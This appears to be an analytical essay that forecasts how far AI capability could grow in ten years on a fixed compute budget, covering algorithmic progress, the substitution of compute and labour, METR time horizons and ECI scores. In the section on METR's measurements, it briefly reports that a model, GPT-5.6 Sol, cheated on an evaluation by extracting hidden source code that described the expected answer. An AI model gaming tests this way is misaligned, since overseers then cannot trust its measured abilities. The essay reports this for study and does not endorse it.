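Limited computing need not prevent large gains. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable improvements worked best at large scale, and the company could also build on research that richer competitors had published.

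### Byrnes's case for a much lower rate

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses work by Gundlach and colleagues to challenge the usual estimates of how fast algorithms improve. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to better data, longer inputs, software tuned to particular chips, and new kinds of training that add abilities without reducing the computing needed for old ones.

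Gains from chip-specific tuning are limited and easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and connecting them lowers the figure to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may report a 1.5x gain from better software. An outsider who has already counted the new chips at full value should not also multiply by 1.5.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware supplied a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, chip-specific tuning 2.5 and better data 8. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. If his factor for hardware is right, everything else together cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9x a year (our arithmetic).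 Byrnes applies his 30% only to learning algorithms, not to all software progress.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x for his overall forecast of 20x |
| Ho's own guess | all kinds of training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues | ability of the best models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
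| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | gain over the LSTM as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | not given |
| Patel and Han | small models with equal compute, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |
| Byrnes | learning algorithms alone, since 2018 | 1.3x | not given |

For a developer whose training runs grow only 1.4x or 1.5x a year, we would give more weight to the estimates in the lower half of the table. The higher ones include gains from catching up or gains that probably came from scale. We would not go as low as the three lowest estimates, mainly because none of them covers reinforcement learning.

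### What happens when experiments stop growing

Developers found all these improvements while their supply of experiment compute was growing. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate, from interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.4 in the research-ideas equation. With that value, the earlier calculation implies that the rate of algorithmic progress would halve about 1.8 years after experiment compute stopped growing, or after about 3.3 years if cheaper chips kept experiment compute growing 1.49x a year (our arithmetic).

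That is close to the two or three years that a commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* guessed for a freeze on both compute and hiring. The commenter also expected a delay before anyone noticed, because companies take time to learn to carry out much larger training runs. If computing growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures are judgements rather than experimental results.

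The length of the delay depends heavily on when computing stops growing. Under one set of the AI Futures Project's assumptions, AI can replace a company's coding staff in 2030. If training and experiment compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If they stop at the start of 2029, it moves only to 2031, because most of the necessary progress would already have happened by then. A fixed annual budget would cause shorter delays, since the same money would still buy more computing each year.

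### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

A company with flat computing could hire more people, or use more AI, to choose its experiments more carefully. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Economists often use this formula:

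research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is research compute and L is research labour. Take a laboratory that starts with one unit of each and adds labour but no compute (our arithmetic):

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10x the labour | Effort with 10,000x the labour | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 15x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 100x | no limit |
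| 2 | 4.3x | about 2,550x | no limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, the two are complements, and adding labour eventually stops helping without more compute. Whether σ is below 1 makes only a modest difference to a company that can only hire people, because it is unlikely to increase its research staff more than tenfold. For a company with millions of AI researchers, it determines whether the software feedback described earlier can continue.

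Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by comparing research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got σ = 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace compute.

Because researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest model, they then replaced research compute with the number of such experiments the company could run. σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more of these large experiments.

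The two results conflict because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. As the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, companies used far more of it per researcher, which looks as if compute could easily replace researchers' work. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without such experiments.

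Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no direct record of research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their data therefore contain no changes over time in the number of large experiments a company could run, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's figures for the same company and year imply a very different split, in which final training runs took less than a tenth of research compute. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The figure of 2.58 is also open to doubt because accounting for the size of the largest models changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

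Tom Davidson answered the argument about large experiments in a note for Forethought a few months before this paper appeared. He suggested that researchers might learn enough from ever smaller experiments. He also argued from the record of the previous ten years, when the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it had not.

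Josephson responds that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than they used a few years ago. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests a further weakness in Davidson's argument. If much of the measured progress came from training larger Transformers, the measured rate could have stayed steady even as researchers found fewer new ideas.

Davidson is also optimistic because more efficient methods let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability, and because the economic estimates of σ, which come from industries such as manufacturing, do not cover workers who become cleverer or think faster. He thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, unlimited AI labour could speed up research about 30-fold on today's chips. At 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, the limit would be about sixfold.

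Even if the estimate near zero is right, we infer from the model that levelling off the annual budget would not by itself slow the search for better methods, provided that the number of large experiments is what limits research. A company that always divides its computing in the same way can run the same number of large experiments whether its budget grows or not, because its largest models grow along with its research compute. However, adding researchers would not help, and improvements that need larger models would still come later.

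### An observation that would settle it

Past data cannot distinguish these possibilities well, because the leading companies' computing, staff and model sizes all grew together. The clearest test would come from a developer whose computing stayed flat for at least three years, long enough for the delayed effects to appear, while its research labour kept growing. If labour grew tenfold, research effort would rise by a factor of 4.3 with an elasticity of 2, but only 1.8 with an elasticity of 0.5. Outsiders would have to judge the developer by improvements at the frontier, because a company that copied stronger competitors could seem to make progress without needing its own experiments.

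Ho suggests watching how software progress changes when researchers run short of compute, and repeating the tests of individual improvements at larger scale. A large developer could do both without waiting for its budget to level off. It could give similar research teams different amounts of compute, then use the same large model to test the improvements each team found.

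## Whether a hundredfold gain in ten years is plausible

Until a developer runs such an experiment, forecasters have to allow for several rates of progress in methods. We calculated how much effective compute would grow over ten years on a fixed annual budget at three such rates, assuming a dollar buys 1.49x as much computing each year. At worst, methods would stop improving when the budget stopped growing, and effective compute would grow 54-fold. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, progress in methods would slow in proportion to growth in computing, from 3x a year to about 1.3x, and we calculate a gain of about 820-fold. If progress continued at 3x a year, the gain would be 3.2 million-fold.

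A hundredfold gain in effective compute is therefore likely unless research nearly stops or chips improve much more slowly. But most people who ask about a hundredfold gain want to know how much more capable AI will be, and that depends on how they measure capability.

### Scales with a zero and scales without one

"A hundred times as much" makes sense only on a scale where zero means none of the thing. Physical compute, effective compute and prices all have such a zero, although the size of effective compute depends on which test researchers use to compare old and new methods. Time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a person, have one too. GPT-5 managed tasks that take a programmer about three hours and GPT-2 managed tasks that take two seconds, so Understanding AI could say that GPT-5's tasks were 5,400 times "harder".

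The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so a doubled score does not mean doubled capability, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calls the index a general "IQ" score for AI, and IQ has the same limitation.

Claims that machines will be many times "smarter" than people have no definite meaning, because nobody has a scale of smartness with a true zero. In June 2024, for example, Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted AI 10,000 times smarter than humans within a decade (Robson 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). He expected human-level AI, an earlier step, to be about ten times smarter. Son later repeated the prediction in Riyadh and gave 2035 as the date. Bridge, reporting that speech for Reuters, wrote that Son also predicted $900 trillion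 of cumulative spending on data centres and chips, but this is probably a misprint, since it is more than seven years of world output.

Even among scales with a zero, the choice of scale can decide the answer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right, the fixed-budget developer eventually catches up because the richer one cannot exceed the ceiling. On measures without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. Log log C grows extremely slowly, since squaring C adds only log 2. Time horizons grow much faster, so the richer developer stays ahead on that measure.

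A simple example shows how the same improvement can look tiny or enormous. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and a model gets each step wrong with probability ε. It has an even chance of completing the task when

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

In our example, the model's error rate per step, ε, falls from 1% to 0.01%. Its accuracy on each step rises by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.99%, but the longest task it can complete half the time grows a hundredfold, from 69 steps to about 6,900.

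Which description is more useful depends on the job. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and would soon stop noticing improvements, while the other wants to hand over the longest possible project and would keep benefiting. Similarly, chess programs may still be getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so another hundredfold gain in playing strength would make no difference to anyone who only wants to beat human players.

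### Compute and the cost of a fixed task

The physical compute that a fixed annual budget buys would not quite grow a hundredfold in ten years. That would take about 11.5 years at 1.49x a year, and nearly 14 years at the long-run rate of 1.4x. If a developer's whole stock of chips is counted, the ten-year gain rises to about 86-fold.

A hundredfold gain is easier to reach when measured by the cost of a fixed task. If better methods save as much in running a model as in training one, that cost falls as fast as effective compute grows. A hundredfold fall would then take about three years if methods kept improving 3x a year, and just under seven if their improvement slowed in proportion to growth in computing. If effective compute grew 4x a year, Genewein and colleagues' more cautious estimate, it would take 3.3 years. The cost would fall less than a hundredfold in ten years only if methods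 hardly improved at all.

We think this is the safest of the hundredfold claims, partly because buyers can observe prices directly and partly because it concerns only work AI can already do.

The ten-year gain on a fixed task depends far more on methods than on chips. If methods improved 1.3x a year instead of 3x, the gain would fall from 3.2 million to about 740. If chips improved 1.4x a year instead of 1.49x, the 3.2 million would fall only by roughly half (our arithmetic).

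### Time horizons if compute grows more slowly

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of time horizons, measured in logarithms, is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. They found a ratio of roughly one to one for OpenAI. At that ratio, a fixed annual budget would lengthen time horizons 29-fold in ten years if chips improved 1.4x a year, or 54-fold if they improved 1.49x a year, both short of a hundredfold.

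Horizons have since grown faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart. That is three doublings, or 8x, a year. If training compute grew 5x a year over the same period, the ratio is

ln 8 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.29

On a fixed annual budget, horizons would then grow by a factor of 1.49^1.29 ≈ 1.67 a year. They would double every 16 months instead of every four, and after ten years they would be about 170 times as long (our arithmetic).

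A hundredfold gain from 16 hours means tasks of 1,600 hours, or about ten working months at METR's 167 hours a month. Reaching that length would take about nine years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can already complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A hundredfold gain from there would mean tasks that take a person about two years.

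The figure of 170 assumes that progress in methods slows as soon as growth in computing does. The research-ideas equation implies a more gradual slowdown. If λ is 0.4, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and experiment compute had been growing 5x a year, methods would improve about 120-fold over the decade, compared with 15-fold if progress slowed at once. The ten-year gain in horizons would then be nearly 900-fold (our calculation), so a gradual slowdown would make a hundredfold gain considerably easier to reach.

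If methods kept improving at 3x a year, the same approach would produce absurd numbers. In the past, effective compute grew 5 × 3 = 15x a year while horizons grew 8x, so a 1% rise in effective compute lengthened horizons by about 0.77%, a slope of 0.77 (ln 8 ÷ ln 15). At that slope, a fixed budget would make horizons about 98,000 times as long in ten years, and a 16-hour horizon would become nearly 800 years of one person's work. With the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured on Llama and Qwen models, the gain would be about 840-fold, still more than a hundredfold.

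No one can say what an 800-year task would be, and even much shorter ones are hard to interpret. In its January note on the measure's limits, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works completely independently. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a human, so they cannot settle the question. A developer also cannot reach a long horizon by adding up short tasks, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

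### Where METR's measurements run out

The forecast of 170-fold also relies on measurements near the limit of what METR could test. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, usually lets it try each one several times and fits a curve to the results. The curve that METR (2026) describes in a March note on its modelling can be written as

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

where t is how long the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

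To estimate h, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail most of them. Its suite of about 230 tasks had none longer than 30 hours. If β is 0.6, which roughly fits Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 50-hour horizon would complete 58% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon would complete 67% (our arithmetic). With only a handful of tasks that long, METR could hardly tell the two models apart. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing suite.

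The uncertainty was already large when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the interval runs from almost no improvement to a horizon about 13 times as long. Comparisons between models are somewhat less uncertain than this suggests, because the models tend to fail on the same tasks.

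METR's March note shows how sensitive the estimates are:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. A few machine-learning tasks, on which the model did unusually well, accounted for nearly all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
- If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which pushes its midpoint towards longer tasks.
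- METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also noisy. About 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might shorten the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

Measurements of how long humans take are scarcest for long tasks, where they matter most. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had them. Cheating also complicates the results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

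Small errors in the trend have large effects over a decade. If an analyst estimates growth of 8x a year from two models released two years apart, and the newer model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, true growth could be anywhere from 5.7x to 11.3x a year. The ten-year gain on a fixed budget could then be anywhere from 73-fold to about 410-fold. The choice of compute figure matters even more. Whitfill and colleagues' formula uses total research compute, for which good recent data are lacking. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was on course to buy only about 2.7 times as much compute as in 2024. Using that growth rate instead of the 5x growth in training compute would raise the ten-year gain to over 4,000-fold (our calculations).

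METR has since raised the ceiling with a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the update, which would raise our ten-year figure from 170-fold to about 310-fold.

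Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If horizons grew a hundredfold on checkable work while judgement barely improved, AI might complete ten-month programming projects but still choose poor projects.

### The same measure on real work

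Companies have begun to publish AI success rates on their own research tasks. These tasks are messier than METR's, so the rates give some idea of how far the benchmark results apply to messier work. A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those taking four to eight hours.

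We fitted METR's curve to these figures, using the middle of each group's range as its task length. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. Although still much shorter than a working week, it grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark horizon. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, but these estimates are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data.

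Naam finds the same slow growth at 80% success between June and October. He estimates the 80% horizon at nine minutes inside Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

If real-work horizons were always a thirtieth of benchmark horizons, they would still grow a hundredfold when the benchmark horizons did. But if the gap kept widening, as Naam argues it has, a hundredfold gain on METR's tasks would mean a smaller gain at work. The success rates may also be misleading, because OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article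 on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Some of the recent improvement may also depend on spending that a fixed budget would not allow. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. If usage kept rising at that monthly rate, it would grow more than 300-fold in a year (our arithmetic). A company on a fixed budget could not sustain growth close to that without making agents far cheaper or cutting back elsewhere.

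Even a real hundredfold gain would have different consequences in different fields. METR found that horizons for tasks that require looking at and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A hundredfold gain in screen tasks would therefore raise their horizon roughly to where the software horizon started, or somewhat higher.

### ECI points instead of multiples

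The ECI cannot rise "a hundredfold", but we can still estimate how many points a fixed annual budget would add. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year while training compute has grown 5x a year. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, each is worth

14 ÷ log₁₀(5) ≈ 20 points

Compute growing 1.49x a year would then add about 3.5 points a year (20 × log₁₀ 1.49), or 35 points in ten years. This calculation attributes the whole past rise to compute, including the part that came from better methods, so it assumes that progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth.

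If methods keep improving 3x a year, the calculation has to use effective compute, which has been growing about 15x a year. A tenfold increase in effective compute then corresponds to 14 ÷ log₁₀(15) ≈ 12 points. On a fixed budget, effective compute would grow 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5x a year, adding about 7.7 points a year, or 77 in ten years. If methods stopped improving, ten years would add only about 21 points (our arithmetic).

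From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by about 41 points. A decade on a fixed budget might therefore bring between half and nearly twice as much progress as those three and a half years.

These estimates assume that the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Benchmark work by Ho and colleagues gives this some support, since it found a strong correlation between their capability index and log compute, as Fogelson and colleagues note. Physical compute would also grow only 54-fold over the decade, far less than the roughly 10,000-fold growth since 2020. Even so, the slope is uncertain. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, which would give 15 points in ten years instead of 35. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the iXBT article, which would give 41 points.

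Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models in METR's sample, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure of four months. The 35 points gained from a fixed budget with slowing progress in methods would equal seven doublings, or a horizon about 120 times as long.

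So the same decade of progress could add fewer ECI points than the industry gained between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra and still make time horizons over a hundred times as long. Both figures describe the same change. Their agreement does not confirm the forecast, because both scales come from benchmarks and the rule of thumb was fitted to models that METR had tested.

### If AI is already speeding up research

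None of these calculations includes software feedback, which could change the results more than any other input. The best outside evidence on it so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, quoted in the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

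Outsiders cannot check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

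This disagreement matters for a fixed budget because acceleration from faster spending would end when spending levelled off, whereas acceleration from AI's own research might continue. Suppose AI doubled the logarithmic rate at which methods improve, from 3x a year to 9x. With chips still improving 1.49x a year, the ECI would rise by about 13 points a year (our arithmetic), close to the current 14 even with a fixed budget.

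We would not extend that rate over ten years, because the feedback might fade or strengthen. Those outcomes are so far apart that a single ten-year number would overstate what anyone knows.

### Which inputs matter most

On a fixed budget, growth in physical compute depends only on how fast chips get cheaper. If that rate slowed from 1.49x to 1.2x a year after five years, as considered earlier, and progress in methods slowed in proportion, the gain in time horizons would also fall, from about 170-fold to 43-fold. A hundredfold longer horizon therefore requires either steady progress in chips or progress in methods that slows less than growth in compute.

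Methods matter most for effective compute and the cost of a fixed task. Time horizons depend on both methods and the calibration. With a doubling time of seven months, as in METR's original paper, and the same 5x growth in compute, the figure of 170 would fall to 19. The ECI forecast depends on methods and on whether the faster rise since 2024 continues.

We think a hundredfold fall in the cost of existing work is likely within ten years on a fixed annual budget. A hundredfold increase in the time horizon on checkable software tasks is plausible but depends on assumptions that researchers have not tested well. We do not extend that judgement to messy work, where the evidence covers less than a year.

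The table below assumes that chips improve 1.49x a year throughout and that the developer always divides its budget the same way. It uses the four-month doubling time for horizons and leaves out software feedback and the one-time gain from building up a stock of chips. All the figures are our own calculations.

| Measure | What happens to methods | Gain in ten years | Years to 100-fold | Years to 10,000-fold | Years to a millionfold |
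|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | makes no difference | 54-fold | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| Effective compute, or the fall in cost of a fixed task | stop improving | 54-fold | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| | slow in proportion to compute | 820-fold | 6.9 | 14 | 21 |
| | keep improving 3x a year | 3.2 million-fold | 3.1 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Time horizon | stop improving | 21-fold | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| | slow in proportion to compute | 170-fold | 8.9 | 18 | 27 |
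| | keep improving 3x a year | 98,000-fold | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12 |
| ECI | stop improving | +21 points | no meaning | no meaning | no meaning |
| | slow in proportion to compute | +35 points | no meaning | no meaning | no meaning |
| | keep improving 3x a year | +77 points | no meaning | no meaning | no meaning |
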